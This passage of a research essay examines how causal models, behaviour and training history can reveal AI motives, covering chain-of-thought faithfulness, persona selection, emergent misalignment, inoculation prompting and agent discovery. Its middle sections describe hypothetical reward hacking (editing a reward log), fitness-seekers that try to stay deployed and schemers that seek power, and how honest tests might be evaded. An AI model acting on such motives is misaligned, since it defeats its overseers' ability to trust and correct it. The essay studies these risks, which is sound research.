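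Checking whether the reasoning mentions the right things is not enough either. Some researchers slip a hint into a question and call the reasoning unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes cases that fail this test and replaces all the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was influencing it, even though it left out the hint. Conversely, reasoning can seem to match a model's internal concepts without having much effect on the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared a score for how well they match with the measured causal effect in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The correlation was only 0.04 on science questions and 0.12 on school maths problems.

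More capable models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. On the logical deduction task of Cox and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters got 64, 72 and 78 per cent of answers right with no written reasoning. GPT-4 solved 93 per cent of the school maths problems even when its reasoning steps were random. Lanham and colleagues had already found that how far a model relies on its reasoning for a given task depends on the model's abilities. A stronger model may therefore solve a problem before it starts to write, even if a weaker model can solve it only by writing out its reasoning.

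## Can behaviour and training history reveal an AI system's motives?

Experiments on activations and written reasoning can show what produced a particular answer. To predict how an AI system will act in an untested situation, researchers often look for a motive, meaning a tendency to choose actions that the system expects to lead to a certain outcome. Researchers can't observe a motive directly, so they infer it from the system's behaviour and training. In their models, the arrows between training, motives and behaviour don't all mean the same thing.

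### Different motives, same behaviour in training

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely the more reward it earns. The reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a quality score from a second AI model. The behavioral selection model treats the assistant as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. A pattern is selected if it gains influence over what the assistant does later, and it gains influence if the actions it favours have that effect. The causal graph is roughly:

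action → tests passed and quality score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

The arrow from reward to influence means that changing only the reward for an action would increase or decrease the influence of the patterns behind that action. Developers can test this by changing the reward and retraining the system.

The model's slogan is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for", but this holds only when the system pursues the correlate in a way that also causes selection. Suppose an assistant aims for a high reward figure in the log file, which is a copy of the figure used in training. If it writes code that passes more tests, both figures rise and training strengthens the aim. Editing the log file raises only the copy, so training doesn't strengthen the aim.

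Many motives meet this condition. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the selection model's author from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three families. Fitness-seekers aim for influence in deployment or for something that directly causes it, such as reward. Schemers aim for something that influence would bring about, such as the power to pursue a long-term goal. The third family consists of mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the quality model, that together earn the highest reward.

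| Motive | In training | Offered high reward for conduct that would prevent its deployment | In deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | earns the most reward | accepts | probably acts as if still in training |
| Influence in deployment | the same | declines | tries to stay deployed |
| A long-term goal | the same | declines | seeks power when it can |
| A mixture of narrower motives | the same | depends on the mixture | depends on the mixture, perhaps much as in training |

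Following the developers' wishes may earn slightly less than any of these. For example, if one of the tests contains a mistake, code that does what the developers wanted will fail it.

When several motives produce the same behaviour, training gives no reason to prefer one of them, just as observational data give Markov equivalent graphs the same score. Any preference has to rest on other considerations. There are far more possible long-term goals than kinds of reward, which favours schemers. But a reward-seeker doesn't have to work out why reward would serve some distant goal, and a mixture of habits needs even less reasoning. The selection model lists such considerations but gives no method for weighing them.

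The third column of the table describes what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer the system control over its own reward in an isolated environment and watch whether it sets the reward to the maximum. This separates reward from influence, which rise together in ordinary training. The test works only if the system believes the offer. Redwood Research warns that training a system to pass such tests might only teach it to distrust them, or might replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which is harder to detect. A well-meaning system could also decline the offer, so declining doesn't show that a system seeks influence.

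Even "reward" can be ambiguous. A system might care about the total reward for an episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward, or only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Language models often get a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case a return-seeker and an episode-seeker act the same way. They can act differently if rewards arrive at different times. Suppose a model can choose between 1 point now and 1.5 points at the next step, and the discount factor γ is ½. The return is 1 for the first option and 0.75 for the second, so a return-seeker takes the point now while an episode-seeker waits. Redwood Research thinks the return-seeker might be safer, because it would be very hard to seize power with a single action.

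The selection model admittedly leaves out important causes. A capable system might reflect on its motives and change them, which could matter more than selection. Copies of a system that share a memory could pass habits to one another, much as people pass on culture. If a system keeps learning after its release, selection continues, so any claim about its motives has to specify a date. The order of training may matter too. If developers catch and penalise a trick early, the system may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

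The definition of a motive is also so broad that we can attribute motives to any system by listing what it does in each situation and calling each action its aim there. A motive that fits past behaviour therefore explains little unless it also predicts behaviour in new situations.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model first learns to represent many kinds of character, because it has to predict text by many kinds of people. Training it to be an assistant then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They suggest asking of each training example what sort of character would give this reply to this message, and they predict that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character.

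This would explain the emergent misalignment of models trained on insecure code, because someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than most people to be malicious. It would also explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, since the old names suggest a nineteenth-century writer.

The reasoning works like Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 1 per cent chance of being malicious and is otherwise helpful. When asked for ordinary code, a malicious character writes insecure code half the time, and a helpful one does so 5 per cent of the time. One insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, or a probability of about 9 per cent. A second example raises the probability to about 50 per cent.

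In the strictest version of this idea, fine-tuning only conditions the model on evidence. Marks and colleagues think this is probably too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88 per cent of the time and with the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of this test, the same model before its assistant training typically gave both results about equal probability. Evidence about the Assistant's character shouldn't affect how a user's coin lands, so training had changed more than the model's view of the Assistant. It may have spread the Assistant's preferences to other text, or given the underlying network preferences of its own.

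### Three graphs behind one explanation

The statement that insecure code makes a model malicious combines three causal graphs:

| Graph | What the arrow asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Character → text in the training corpus | A person's traits affect what they write | Studying people and their writing |
| Training data → weights | Different data would have produced a different model | Training copies on different data |
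| Internal state → output | A different state during a run would have produced a different reply | Changing activations, as in the steering experiments on persona features |

(Weights are the numbers in the network that training adjusts.)

In the first graph, malice is a cause of insecure code, so the code is evidence of malice. An arrow from code to malice would imply that writing insecure code makes its author malicious. In the second graph, the code is a cause, but it changes a model's weights rather than the code's author. Its presence in the fine-tuning data doesn't show that a malicious assistant wrote it, because researchers chose it for an experiment. The third graph describes a trained model in use. An insecure line that the model writes can affect the rest of that conversation, since models use their own output as evidence, but it doesn't change the weights.

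The persona model's predictions depend only on the association between malice and insecure code in the corpus, not on which way the arrow in the first graph points. Their success is therefore no evidence about what makes people malicious.

Testing the second graph requires changing the training data, and some of the best evidence for the persona model comes from experiments that did this. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. This result is harder to explain with the behavioral selection model, because the training contained no examples of such answers to reward. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the original training text made the resulting assistant behave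 worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

Even if the Assistant's replies always come from some character, it may be unclear which one. Marks and colleagues imagine a language model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who doesn't know, and the denial would be the same. A follow-up question about 2022 might help, since Bob couldn't answer it, but the model could switch back to Alice before answering. The essay *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues more generally that cataloguing behaviour on a fixed range of prompts can't distinguish motives that produce the same behaviour on those prompts. It recommends adding evidence from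 inside the model and from interventions.

### Changing the instruction during training

One such intervention, called inoculation prompting, keeps a bad reply in the training data but changes the instruction before it. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child acting rather than bullying.

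In the graph for a single reply, malice → insecure code ← request, the code is a collider because both malice and a request can cause it. Once we have seen the code, learning that someone requested it makes malice less likely. Suppose both characters in the invented example write insecure code 90 per cent of the time when asked to. Seeing them write requested insecure code then leaves the probability of malice at 1 per cent, however many examples there are.

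However, the bad behaviour hasn't gone away. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well when given no instruction, or one to be helpful, honest and harmless, but easily became misaligned again when told "You are evil". Instructions that merely mentioned writing code brought back some of the misalignment. The training had tied the behaviour to certain contexts, so tests without those contexts would have missed it.

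Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an inoculating instruction produces the unwanted behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour remains in ordinary use afterwards. Developers can therefore compare instructions without training a model on each one. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in experiments on emergent misalignment, such instructions often fail to produce the behaviour at all, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. After trying ten rewordings, the researchers got more misalignment by telling the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

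These results fit the persona model, in which the request in the example works by making a helpful character likely to write the code. They also fit a simpler explanation, that training has little left to change if the instruction already produces the behaviour. A third explanation, the behavioral selection model, is that the new instruction lets a system that follows instructions earn full reward, so training no longer favours worse motives over obedience. All three predict that inoculation will reduce misbehaviour, so its success doesn't show which is right.

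### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

One might first ask whether a system has a motive at all. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

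The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. A sensible mouse chooses right every time, and so does a clockwork mouse that can only turn right.

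To tell the real mouse from the clockwork one, an experimenter has to change how the world works and let the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, or the ice makes the mouse slip three times in four, going left becomes the better choice, and only the real mouse will switch. Moving the cheese once without the mouse's knowledge wouldn't distinguish them.

Kenton and colleagues draw this by giving each variable an extra node for the mechanism that determines it. These nodes are like Dawid's decision nodes, but they can influence one another. The ordinary arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to the cheese it gets. The arrows between mechanisms run the other way, from the rules for slipping and for placing the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing. The mouse learned those rules in earlier rounds, so no influence travels back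 in time.

Further experiments show what the mouse's goal is. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. It would still respond to changes in how its position affects the cheese, and the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the cheese is the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right graph under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and that an experimenter can alter every mechanism in a way the agents can learn about.

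By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, since it wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. A policy from reinforcement learning usually doesn't count once its weights are frozen, but the training process does. A language model that adapts its behaviour when its prompt describes new effects of its actions could arguably count even with frozen weights.

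*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the graph includes the mechanism nodes, although the system is essentially the same whether or not the graph shows them. It proposes a graded measure of goal-directedness that works on ordinary causal Bayesian networks. The objection is fair, but a graph without mechanism nodes can't represent the experiments that distinguish the mouse from its clockwork double.

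Those nodes can also reveal a motive that an ordinary graph does not show. Some researchers worry that recommendation systems push people towards extreme opinions because extreme opinions make clicks easier to predict. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and their graph suggested that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether it has this incentive depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how recommendations influence people will change the model's predictions, and the system will adapt its policy in response. The original graph is the same whether or not developers build the user model this way.

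### What behaviour leaves open

Often nobody can run the necessary experiments before a system is in use. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an observer can still predict. They assume that the AI knows the effects of each of its decisions in its training environment and picks the decision with the best expected result according to its world model. This world model is a structural causal model that fits the AI's behaviour, and it needn't correspond to anything in the AI's network.

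In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure, Z, also affects recovery, and Z = 1 for 40 per cent of patients. A works for 60 per cent of all patients and B for 40 per cent, so the AI prescribes A. The hospital then starts giving everyone a second drug that sets Z to 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything seen so far but not on what happens next:

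| | Recover with A | Recover with B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, both models | 60% | 40% | A |
| With the second drug, first model | 80% | 20% | A |
| With the second drug, second model | 40% | 80% | B |

The data do limit what A's and B's success rates could be with the second drug. That drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients who already had Z = 1, all of whom recover with A and half with B. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond when Z is 1, so anywhere from none to all of them might recover. A's success rate could be anything from 40 to 100 per cent, and B's anything from 20 to 80 per cent. The AI's preference gap, A's expected success rate minus B's, lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since this range includes zero, we can't rule out either choice.

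When the outcome is success or failure and the AI has no other information about the patient, their theorem says that an observer can rule out B exactly when

P(success and Z = 1 | do(A)) + P(failure and Z = 1 | do(B)) > 1

In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the treatment doesn't affect Z, neither term can exceed P(Z = 1), so the condition can hold only if more than half of patients already had Z = 1. Suppose 90 per cent did. Suppose also that 80 per cent of all patients given A had Z = 1 and recovered, while 50 per cent of all those given B had Z = 1 and didn't recover. The sum is then 1.3, so A must be at least 30 percentage points better and the AI won't choose B. The prediction is safest when the new situation resembles most of the old ones.

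Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range of motives it could have. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed and not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any of them.

Some beliefs are even harder to infer than future choices. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair, in the AI's view, if the AI believes that the result would have been equally good had the person belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this belief, and also with the belief that the decision is very unfair. Behaviour narrows down the AI's beliefs about harm slightly more. In the medical example, the AI could believe that choosing A over B harms anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of patients, meaning that they don't recover with A but would have with B.

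These results assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve, which is often what is in doubt. Suppose the AI aims for its own notion of health, which is present in at least 90 per cent of the cases that doctors count as recoveries. The preference gap is then guaranteed only to lie between −0.64 and 0.82, rather than between −0.4 and 0.8. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to the doctors', the range is −1 to 1, the widest possible.
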